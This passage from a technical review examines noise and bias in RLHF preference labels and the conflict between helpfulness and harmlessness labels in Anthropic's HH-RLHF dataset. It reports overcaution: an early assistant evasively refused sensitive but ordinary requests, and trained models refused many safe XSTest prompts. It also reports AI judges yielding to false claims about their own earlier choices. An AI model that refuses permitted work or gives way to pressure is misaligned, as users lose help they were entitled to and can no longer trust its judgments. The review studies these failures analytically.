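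Ghafouri and colleagues argue that only unsystematic errors average out. This is their answer to the possible objection that RLHF works well in practice, which suggests that the errors do average out. They concede that nobody has shown that filtering by their measures produces a better reward model, that the problem may be uncommon in other datasets, and that human preferences may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers.

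Cost is a weaker objection. Suppose a developer pays 50 cents each for 10,000 labels. Asking annotators to repeat 5% of them would add $250 to a $5,000 bill, and would at least identify the people whose answers are close to random.

### Scores against choices

The form of a question can also affect annotators' judgments. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected judgments on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the two answers in each pair and could call them equal. After the researchers combined three people's judgments in each format, the scores and the choices conflicted on about 59% of pairs.

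Most of these conflicts were between a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners on only 14.2% of pairs. Different people gave the scores and the choices, so some conflict would be expected even if the format had stayed the same. If a tie against a winner counts as half a match, a fourth person who chose between the same pairs matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, and the two formats matched about 63% of the time. The format may still have had some effect, because combined judgments should agree more than a single person's do, but most of the 59% is probably ordinary disagreement between people.

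The same experiment provides better evidence that the format matters when people evaluate trained systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each for best-of-64 sampling from Alpaca. Human evaluators then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When they chose between answers, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When they scored each answer separately, the advantage of training on choices disappeared, with gains of 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

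Scores and choices agree much better when the same person gives both at once. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released choices that HelpSteer2's annotators had made just after scoring the same answers. Preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. This doesn't show that people would agree with themselves on another day, since someone who has just scored one answer higher has an obvious reason to choose it. The choices did add detail, because annotators still preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

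### The wording of the question

In a real dataset, it is hard to tell whether a new question has changed people's judgment or only revealed a different part of it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this difficulty by teaching participants what to value. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses points for moving and gains points for collecting coins and reaching its destination, then compared short sections of two routes.

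Participants can sensibly make this comparison in at least two ways. They can count the points earned within each section, called partial return, or judge how far each section departs from the best possible decisions, called regret. A route that collects a coin while driving away from the destination might have the higher partial return but also the higher regret.

One group of nine people answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" A second group of nine was asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third which path reflected better decision-making. The outcomes question moved choices toward partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The decision-making question moved them slightly toward regret, but not significantly. In another version of the game, which had tunnels to random places, asking which path people would prefer "to start with" significantly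 moved choices toward regret, although the researchers had designed the question to favor a different standard.

Stronger interventions had clearer effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some participants the points or regret for each section, and trained others to calculate them. Both methods significantly shifted choices toward whichever measure participants were shown or taught. But in a follow-up, people who learned to calculate regret in one game did not keep using it in another, possibly because they were tired.

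These experiments show that people with the same goal can give different labels when the question or their training changes. They don't show how large the effect would be for chatbot answers. Annotators usually compare single answers, where the difference between partial return and regret mostly disappears. They might still interpret "better", "more helpful" and "safer" differently.

### The order of the answers

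Few studies have directly measured order effects in people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues define a test for them but did not run it. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a suitable design, in which annotators judge 15 pairs of model outputs and then judge the same pairs with the two outputs in reverse order. Someone who chose at random would pick the same position both times on about half of the pairs, which could be mistaken for a strong order effect. Researchers would therefore also need to show annotators some pairs twice in the same order, so that they could subtract ordinary inconsistency.

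The other evidence, from HelpSteer2, is indirect. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. If order caused the whole difference, being second would add about 0.13 to an answer's reward margin. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later answer may make a stronger impression, but also that better models may have written more of the second answers.

Bansal and colleagues' data rule out the second explanation, because all their answers came from one model. Their annotators chose the second answer on 37.1% of pairs and the first on 32.0%, the same gap of 5.1 points. When other people scored the answers separately, the second answer scored higher on 30.0% of pairs and the first on 29.1%. An order effect would produce this pattern, but with only 500 pairs, the 5.1-point gap could easily be chance.

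If developers randomize the order of the answers, a small order effect mostly adds random error. But if long answers appear second more often, the reward model could learn an exaggerated preference for length.

### The state of the annotator

An annotator's judgment might also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work under prolonged stress, or with distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation and delay practical advice. The paper has no data from annotators under these conditions. Its evidence that the conditions exist comes mainly from content moderators, who have reported heavy workloads, repeated exposure to abuse and little psychological support.

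Their model of the effect is simple. Let p₀ be the usual chance that an annotator prefers A, f the fraction of labels that people give in the altered state, and δ the change in their chance of preferring A. The overall chance is then

p = p₀ + f · δ.

If 20% of labels come from people in this state and their chance of preferring A rises by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a reward margin of 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not reduce the shift.

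Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to measure. In another of their hypothetical examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group. Their labels are as informative as those of about 48 independent annotators. Checking agreement would not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878 by dropping outlying votes and contested pairs, but this kind of filtering would keep any shift that most annotators shared.

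Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that an annotator's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content. Only companies with records of individual annotators can test this. The other four predictions are about how trained models behave. One is that models should become more validating mainly on prompts about grief, abuse or loneliness, and change little on factual questions. The proposed pilot study would look for this pattern in three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3, but a positive result could equally come from the training data or from a developer's decision to make the model warmer.

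## Swapped labels and their effect on reward models

People can fail to notice when a choice they made seconds earlier is swapped. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to each judge 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the answer the worker had rejected. Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

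Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still hadn't noticed 70% by the end.

### What people remember of their choices

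Wu had language models compare each justification with both answers. In 69 cases (34.5%) it matched the answer the worker had originally chosen, in 42 (21%) it matched the swapped-in answer, and in 71 (35.5%) it was too vague to match either. One worker chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then praised the swapped-in answer, in which Lucifer was itself a planet, as "specific and accurate". A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that someone made a choice for the stated reason, or that they made the choice at all.

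The 91% figure probably overstates how much people forgot. Eleven workers objected to at least one swap, and nine others objected to none but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) reports evidence from pupil size and behavior that people can detect a swap without reporting it. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* concludes that poor memory alone doesn't produce the effect. Some of Wu's workers may have noticed something odd and blamed the website.

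The experiment is also weak evidence about the original choices. Workers clicked an answer before the swap, and an ordinary annotation system would have stored that click, so an undetected swap doesn't put a wrong label into a dataset. Someone can choose for good reasons and still miss a substitution a moment later. Repeated comparisons would test whether the choices were stable, but Wu leaves them for future work. The workers matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, but that figure measures disagreement between different people.

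A swap might still influence later labels. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that, immediately after a swap, people in earlier experiments liked the swapped-in option more.

Wu also told fifteen AI judges, calmly and falsely, that they had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Four of the fifteen accepted it significantly more often when their earlier reasoning was removed from the conversation. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the judges to reconsider, the median judge gave in 91% of the time.

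### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu reversed the labels on a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on them as reward models. Both are much smaller than most reward models in commercial use. Wu estimates that DeBERTa's average reward margin on unaltered test pairs halved when 16.3% of the training labels were reversed, and Gemma's when 32.6% were.

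Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which a model scores the preferred answer higher, fell only slightly with up to 30% of labels reversed. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% reversed labels, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It dropped to chance, a loss of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Individual verdicts changed more than accuracy did. At 30%, DeBERTa disagreed with the model trained on unaltered labels on about 20% of test pairs. That works out to about 12% of pairs changing from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right.

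Other experiments have found similar tolerance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced at random and 75.7% with half replaced. The shares of labels replaced aren't directly comparable with Wu's percentages, because a random two-way label is right half the time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend was the same as with noiseless labels, though the paper's theory predicts that the trend will appear only with more comparisons.

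When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, most of the signal survived, but reversing the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa disagreed with the original model on 40% of test pairs after training with errors on the close pairs, compared with 23% after training with errors on the clear ones. This is surprising, since reversing a close pair should move its margin less. Wu doesn't explain how the margins used to select pairs were measured, which makes the result hard to interpret. Wu suggests that real errors also concentrate on close pairs. The evidence is that the AI judges accepted false claims more readily when their choice had gone against the human label.

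Wu then tested the reward models with best-of-N sampling. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected its highest-scoring answer from samples of up to 64. Wu scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on unaltered labels. Selecting with a model trained on unaltered labels raised this score by 0.335. When 50% of the training labels were reversed, the gain was effectively zero, so selection was no better than picking at random. Yet the corrupted model's own score for its selections kept rising as the sample size grew. This would happen with any scores that vary, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer therefore can't use a rise in the selecting model's own score as evidence that answers are improving.

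### Why symmetric error preserves majorities

The Bradley-Terry model explains why margins shrink while accuracy holds. Suppose people prefer A with probability p, and every label has the same chance e of flipping, whichever answer it favors. A recorded label for A comes either from a preference for A that didn't flip or from a preference for B that did:

recorded share for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

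Suppose a share p = 0.80 of labels would favor response A without swaps, and each label has a probability e = 0.2 of being swapped. The recorded share favoring A is then 0.68, and the margin between the two responses' scores, which is the log odds of that share, falls from 1.39 to 0.75. As long as e is below 0.5, most recorded labels still favor A, so A still scores higher.

The formula also implies that any margin halves by the time 25% of labels are flipped, and that large margins halve sooner. A margin of 2.7 halves at about 16%, so DeBERTa's result is roughly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts and isn't a sign of unusual fragility. Gemma's margin halves at 32.6%, later than a perfect fit would allow. Its training may have stopped short of the best fit, or the estimate may be imprecise because Wu fitted a curve to only five error rates.

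Symmetric error preserves the order of answers that annotators compare directly, but it can reverse the order of answers linked only through other comparisons. Suppose A beats C by a margin of 3, B beats D by 1, and D beats C by 1.5, so A should score 0.5 above B. With an error rate of e = 0.2, the three margins shrink to 1.22, 0.57 and 0.80, which puts B 0.16 above A. The order reverses because large margins shrink proportionally more, and A's lead over C comes from one large margin while B's comes from two smaller ones.

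*Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) shows that the logistic loss, the usual choice for reward models, is not guaranteed to preserve order when labels are noisy. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose losses for which the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add to the same constant. Symmetric flips then rescale the total loss without changing which reward model minimizes it. They also prove that an ideally trained policy improves on its starting model if the reward model gets the ranking right, even if its margins are wrong.

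An order effect behaves much like symmetric error if developers randomize the order. If answer A's true margin over answer B is 1 and coming first adds 1 to an answer's margin, annotators prefer A 88% of the time when it comes first (a margin of 2) and 50% when it comes second (a margin of 0). The average is 69%, which gives a fitted margin of 0.80. If A always came first, the fitted margin would be 2. Developers who record the order can add a position term to the Bradley-Terry model, which would recover the true margin of 1 in this example. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes this extension, which dates from 1977.

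Order effects among human annotators seem much smaller than this. Even a bias of 0.13, the estimate from HelpSteer2, would reduce a margin of 1 only to 0.996. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers in reverse order, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

### Errors that follow the content

Swapped labels can reverse the ranking a reward model learns when the swaps consistently favor one kind of answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one. If 20% of labels flip at random, 56% of the recorded labels still favor the accurate answer. If the same number of flips all fall on labels for the accurate answer, only 40% favor it, and the reward model learns to prefer the flattering one.

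In terms of margins, a bias of size b toward some feature gives

recorded margin = true margin + b × (feature in A − feature in B).

Randomizing the order of the answers removes a bias toward the first position because each answer comes first half the time. It has no effect on a bias toward a feature of an answer, because the feature stays with the answer in either position. Nishimori and colleagues' proof that random order makes one-sided errors symmetric therefore applies less widely than one of their examples suggests. In that example, an annotator always favors GPT-4's answers over those of an older model. Shuffling the answers doesn't change which one GPT-4 wrote, and a reward model could learn to recognize GPT-4's style.

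Annotators do make errors of this kind. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred more assertive answers and that assertiveness distorted their judgments of errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studied pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. It proved that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, agreement receives a higher reward on average exactly when the average log-odds of annotators' choices favor it. A few pairs with lopsided preferences can therefore outweigh many with mild ones. For example, nine pairs on which 60% of annotators prefer agreement count for less than one pair on which 99% prefer the correction.

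In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reversed labels according to features of the answers, such as length, instead of at random. With 30% of labels reversed, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO fell about 13 points, from 68% to 55%, compared with 4.5 points in Wu's experiment with random errors. This difference fits the arithmetic, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models, data and training methods differ.

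### Weighting and correcting labels

Xu and colleagues address this by letting the flip rate e vary from pair to pair. They estimate it from the answers' length, the reward margin and how predictable the text is to the model, then train with the formula above. A label with an estimated flip rate of 0.5 has no effect, and one with a higher rate counts as the opposite preference. The method kept accuracy at 71% when 30% of labels were reversed. However, they generated the experiment's label errors with the same type of statistical model that the method fits. Their proof that the method matches training on correct labels holds only if the estimated flip rates are accurate.

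Other methods use information about who gave each label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine an annotator's estimated reliability with the current model's own prediction. If an annotator is right 90% of the time, but the model gives the recorded preference only a 5% chance, the probability that the label is correct is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

Training then gives the label a weight of 0.32 and its reverse a weight of 0.68, and the annotator's reliability score moves toward the average of such probabilities. On MultiPref, the method raised a Llama-3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. Cao and colleagues prove that the method finds annotators' true reliability if the model's predictions already match people's true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned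 starting model could cause the method to give wrong labels too much weight.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combines several annotators' labels for each pair to infer a single underlying preference, which can be a tie. The method also estimates each annotator's typical mistakes and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. It classifies 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple aggregation, and leaves them out of training. For a Llama-3 model trained with DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate, as scored by an AI judge, from 35.6% to 38.3%. But this improvement doesn't show that the discarded disagreements were errors. Some could reflect the differences in taste that Zhang and colleagues found in the same dataset.

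Both methods assume that each comparison has one true preference, which annotators report with varying accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary of diverse judgments, not as the only correct answer. Even so, an annotator who always prefers caution about the light switch would look unreliable if most others prefer practical steps.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) presents a method that needs only one label per pair and no annotator identities. It first fits a model to all the labels, then gives less weight to labels that the model contradicts and reverses some of those it contradicts most strongly. The paper also proves a limit on what any method can detect from one label. If flipped and correct labels were equally likely beforehand, even a developer who knew the true margin would have a 1 / (1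 + e^|margin|) chance of misjudging whether a label had been flipped. That chance is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Errors on close pairs, which did the most damage in Wu's experiment, are therefore the hardest to find.

Luo and colleagues' guarantees also require the first fit to point in the right direction. If most annotators share a bias, the first fit will learn it, and the method may then reverse the labels of the annotators who don't share it.

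## Anthropic's single reward model for helpful and harmless comparisons

The HH-RLHF labels that Wu reversed already contained a conflict, because Anthropic had collected them under two different instructions. ("HH" stands for helpful and harmless.) For the helpfulness set, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to ask a language model for help with any text-based task and to choose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each step. For the harmlessness set, they asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into harmful behavior (red teaming) and to choose the more harmful answer. Anthropic trained a single reward model on both sets, treating the less harmful answer in the harmlessness set as the preferred one.

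For example, if a user wants to rob a bank, a detailed plan is both the more helpful and the more harmful answer, so the two instructions produce opposite labels.

The first round of collection produced about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added about 74,000 on helpfulness but only 2,000 on harmlessness, so helpfulness comparisons make up about 73% of the total.

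### Varying the mixture

To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. At each size, they varied the training data from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data could not explain differences between mixtures. They tested each model on new comparisons of both kinds.

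Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons scored far below chance on the other kind. Scores that low mean that the preference a model learned from one set carried over to the other, where it usually favored the response that labelers had rejected. A model trained only on helpfulness tends to favor answers that comply with harmful requests, and one trained only on harmlessness tends to favor unhelpful answers to ordinary requests.

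Models trained on a mixture could do well on both sets, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. The larger models' average accuracy was nearly flat across the middle of the range and dropped steeply only near the two ends, while the smaller models' accuracy had a distinct peak in the middle. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept all the data but gave the harmlessness comparisons up to ten times as much weight. The heaviest weighting reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

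When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the mixture, large reward models lost no accuracy on either the summaries or the original data, so combining different tasks was not itself the problem. However, models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning that their margins were smaller than their accuracy justified, while models trained only on helpfulness were well calibrated.

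### The assistant of 2022

Anthropic used these reward models to train an assistant, with a KL penalty so small (β = 0.001) that it probably had little effect. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness being easier to learn. To score well on a red-team prompt, a policy only had to recognize it and reply with something like "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes skill. During training, the policy's scores on red-team prompts rose to the top of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well inside their range.

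The labels also contained little guidance on how to refuse well. Red-teamers continued each conversation from the more harmful answer, so after the first turn the data rarely showed a thoughtful response to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain its objections and perhaps talk the user out of the plan.

In a later audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness set that ended in the preferred answer. The model declined on safety grounds or explained the harm in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5%, the answer was harmless because the model failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense. In the remaining 43.7%, the answer was still harmful and was preferred only because the alternative was worse. These shares are approximate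 because only one person judged each conversation, but labels like these clearly reward failing to answer.

Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The final assistant was uneven on sensitive questions. It declined to say who the most beautiful person is, and it said it had no opinion on same-sex marriage but then answered anyway. When asked whether people with mental illness are crazy, however, it said no and explained why. It was much harder to provoke than an assistant trained only for helpfulness, though crowdworkers preferred the helpfulness-only assistant when they judged helpfulness alone.

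Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described the evasiveness as a significant problem. The assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In their new method, a language model following written principles supplied the harmlessness labels, while humans still supplied the helpfulness labels. They again trained one reward model on the mixture. The new assistant explained its objections instead of evading, though the policy also had an extra round of training on its own corrected answers, so the new labels may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic thus reduced the evasiveness while keeping both aims in one reward model, whereas Meta later used two separate reward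 models for Llama 2-Chat.

### How the prompt reveals the instruction

A single reward model doesn't have to average the two instructions, because it takes the prompt as input, and the annotator's instruction can usually be inferred from the prompt.

Chehbouni and colleagues found that conversations in the helpfulness set covered subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while those in the harmlessness set covered subjects such as digital piracy and alcohol and contained many slurs and words about crime. The two sets shared only one topic, generic talk between user and assistant. Bai and colleagues used the internal activity of a 52-billion-parameter language model to distinguish red-team prompts from helpfulness prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.85 using no harmful examples and 0.94 using ten. A reward model is trained on tens of thousands of examples, and its input includes the whole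 conversation, with any harmful answers that a red-teamer chose earlier.

Bai and colleagues suggested that their reward models "may essentially be learning to first classify the data" and then to score answers accordingly. This would also explain why the assistant kept giving evasive answers after one objectionable message, since that message makes everything after it look like red teaming.

Consider an ordinary request, how to roast a squash, and a borderline one, how to get onto a Wi-Fi network without the password. The second could come from someone locked out of their own router or from someone who wants to use a neighbor's. For each request, one answer gives the steps and the other declines. Suppose that 90% of annotators choose the steps under the helpfulness instruction, for either request. Under the harmlessness instruction, 20% choose the steps for the Wi-Fi request, and the squash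 request never comes up. If a share q of the Wi-Fi labels comes from the helpfulness set, then

share of Wi-Fi labels for the steps = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q).

The best-fitting reward margins in favor of giving the steps are as follows, if q equals helpfulness's share of the whole dataset.

| Request | 27% helpfulness data | 50% | 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roasting a squash | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Getting onto a Wi-Fi network | −0.45 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

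The mixture of helpful and harmless comparisons has no effect on the squash request, because all of that request's labels come from one instruction. For the Wi-Fi request, the mixture alone determines which answer wins. The reward model averages the labels here because it doesn't see which instruction produced each one. A later experiment on the same data tried to detect this hidden context. A small model that can't tell many prompts apart would have to treat more of them like the Wi-Fi request, which would explain why the mixture mattered more for small models.

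A score that depends on the prompt doesn't necessarily combine two separate goals. A reward model could score every answer as its usefulness minus four times its harm. The squash recipe, with a usefulness of 2 and a harm of 0, would score 2. Instructions for breaking into a neighbor's network, with a usefulness of 2 and a harm of 1, would score −2. If refusals score 0, the recipe scores higher than a refusal and the break-in instructions score lower, even though the trade-off is the same in both cases.

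This rule and a rule that detects the instruction should give different results on harmless prompts that resemble red teaming. XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution, includes such prompts, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process, along with prompts that a model should refuse. Chehbouni and colleagues ran it on three older language models that they had trained with DPO on the full dataset. The models refused 44% to 63% of the unsafe prompts and 16% to 34% of the safe ones. Versions trained only on the helpfulness set refused almost no prompts.

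Refusals of safe prompts were tied to particular words. When Chehbouni and colleagues inserted the names of different groups into safe questions about discrimination, the model based on GPT-2 refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Naming a group doesn't make a question harmful, so the model seems to have learned partly from vocabulary that distinguishes the two sets. However, a rule that weighs usefulness against harm would make the same mistakes if it estimated harm badly. The refusal counts also include some responses where the models failed to understand the question, because the researchers detected refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", which the models used in both cases.

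### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared reward models trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness sets of the dataset with models trained on either set alone. They trained all three kinds from each of six pretrained language models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters), using three random seeds, for 54 reward models in all. They tested the reward models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from public benchmarks.

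Tanwar and Atanasova's main measure is retention, the share of test items the mixed model got right out of those that at least one of the two specialized models got right. Average retention was 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that training on both aims causes substantial interference.

Retention can overstate the loss because it compares one model with the combined successes of two models that have opposite tendencies. Average accuracy gives a different result.

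| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 helpfulness tasks | 51% | 44% | 50% |
| 8 harmlessness tasks | 31% | 71% | 61% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| XSTest, should respond | 91% | 6% | 64% |

On helpfulness tasks, the mixed models were only about one point less accurate than the helpfulness specialists. Much of the missing 43% probably consists of items that only the harmlessness specialists got right. For example, in one set of pairs where the worse answer is deceptively attractive, the harmlessness specialists were right 74% of the time, the helpfulness specialists 23% and the mixed models 21%.

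The mixed models did worse than the harmlessness specialists on harmlessness tasks. On one set of dangerous requests, the specialists were 96% accurate and the mixed models 42%. A lean toward helpfulness isn't surprising, since most of the training comparisons were about helpfulness and Bai and colleagues had found small models sensitive to the mixture.

The XSTest results are the best evidence that the mixed models use the prompt. A model that always preferred refusing would get 100% on the first XSTest row and 0% on the second, and one that always preferred complying would get the reverse, so either model's total would be 100. Both kinds of specialist come close to this, with totals of 105 and 103. The mixed models' total is 150, so they had learned to separate safe from unsafe requests, which neither specialist could do.

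Even when a mixed model chose correctly, its margins were smaller than the specialists'. This resembles the underconfidence that Bai and colleagues reported, and the Wi-Fi example gives a reason to expect it from a model that often cannot identify which instruction applied.

### Neurons that serve both aims

A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given piece of text. For each specialist, Tanwar and Atanasova also listed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. The lists for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. But both specialists started from the same pretrained network, so a neuron that responds strongly to almost any text would be on both lists, and the comparison with random lists doesn't correct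 for this.

The researchers next set groups of neurons to zero in the mixed models. Removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while removing neurons on only one list lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared neurons are important, but this doesn't show that they contain a conflict. Removing them usually weakened whatever tendency the model had, which general damage to the model could also do. For example, accuracy on the XSTest prompts that a model should refuse fell from 87% to 62%, while accuracy on one set of misleading pairs rose from 21% to 36%.

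Activation patching is a more direct test. Tanwar and Atanasova ran each of the two specialist models and a mixed model on the same text, then separately copied each specialist's activations for the shared neurons into the mixed model. They recorded whether the two patches changed accuracy in the same direction (+1), in opposite directions (−1), or not at all (0). If the shared neurons held features useful for both aims, the patches should mostly have changed accuracy in the same direction.

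On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, so the two specialists usually pushed the mixed model in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the averages were nearly the same, at −0.04 and +0.09. The evidence that shared neurons encode incompatible aims therefore comes mostly from the harmlessness tasks. The measure also counts small and large changes equally.

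*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some supporting evidence from larger models. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness set. They then copied activations between the two versions of each model for about 15,000 shared neurons. In all three models, activations from the helpfulness version made the harmlessness version more helpful and less safe, and the reverse patch had the opposite effect. These models are policies, so the pattern isn't limited to small reward models. However, the training method can only rescale activations, so any difference in what the two versions learned had to appear in their activations. Chen and colleagues also didn't patch a model trained on both sets.

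### Separate objectives, averaging or interference?

Opposite effects from patching could mean that two aims compete for the same neurons, as Tanwar and Atanasova argue. They could also mean that the neurons act as a switch between favoring answers and favoring refusals. Suppose a neuron is highly active on requests for recipes and quiet on requests for weapons, and that high activation favors answering. Copying in activations from a model that nearly always favors answering would push the score one way, and copying them from a model that nearly always favors refusing would push it the other, even if the mixed model used the neuron correctly. Researchers could test this by checking whether the mixed model's activations resemble the helpfulness specialist's on ordinary prompts and the harmlessness specialist's on dangerous ones.

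Simple averaging across all prompts doesn't fit the XSTest results, although it probably happens on borderline requests. Interference is a more plausible explanation, at least in small models. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the mixed version of the smallest SmolLM2 model was about 6 points less accurate than the specialists on their own sets, but the gap was only about 1 point for the largest. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models handle the mixture better, and suggests that much of the interference comes from limited capacity. However, the largest GPT-2 model still had a gap of about 5 points, with large differences between seeds. Tanwar and Atanasova tested only two older or small model families on a single dataset, so their results may not generalize to the much larger reward models that companies use.

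It is harder to tell whether a mixed model has two separate objectives or one fixed trade-off between usefulness and harm. The labels can't show which, because each one compares two answers to the same prompt and so constrains only the difference between their scores. They don't determine how much a good recipe is worth compared with a good refusal. A reward model can fit both sets of comparisons perfectly without ranking outcomes consistently across them.

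## How a reward model averages over context it cannot see

If the prompt doesn't reveal which instruction an annotator followed, a reward model has to merge the conflicting labels into one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score measures. They write the value of an answer to an annotator as u(a, z), where a stands for everything the reward model receives (the prompt and the answer) and z stands for the hidden context. Even the day of the week or a momentary lapse of judgment can count as hidden context. In any one context the annotator picks the answer with the higher utility, so the labels reveal only how often each answer wins:

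P(a preferred to b) = share of contexts z in which u(a, z) > u(b, z),

with ties counting as half. Disagreement between people, inconsistency within one person and conflicting instructions all fit this definition, so one theorem covers all three.

### Ranking by average win rate

The theorem states that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Ernst Zermelo had the key equation in 1929, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Their review covers research that applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, to AI training.

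Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. The table compares their choices with the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model.

| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
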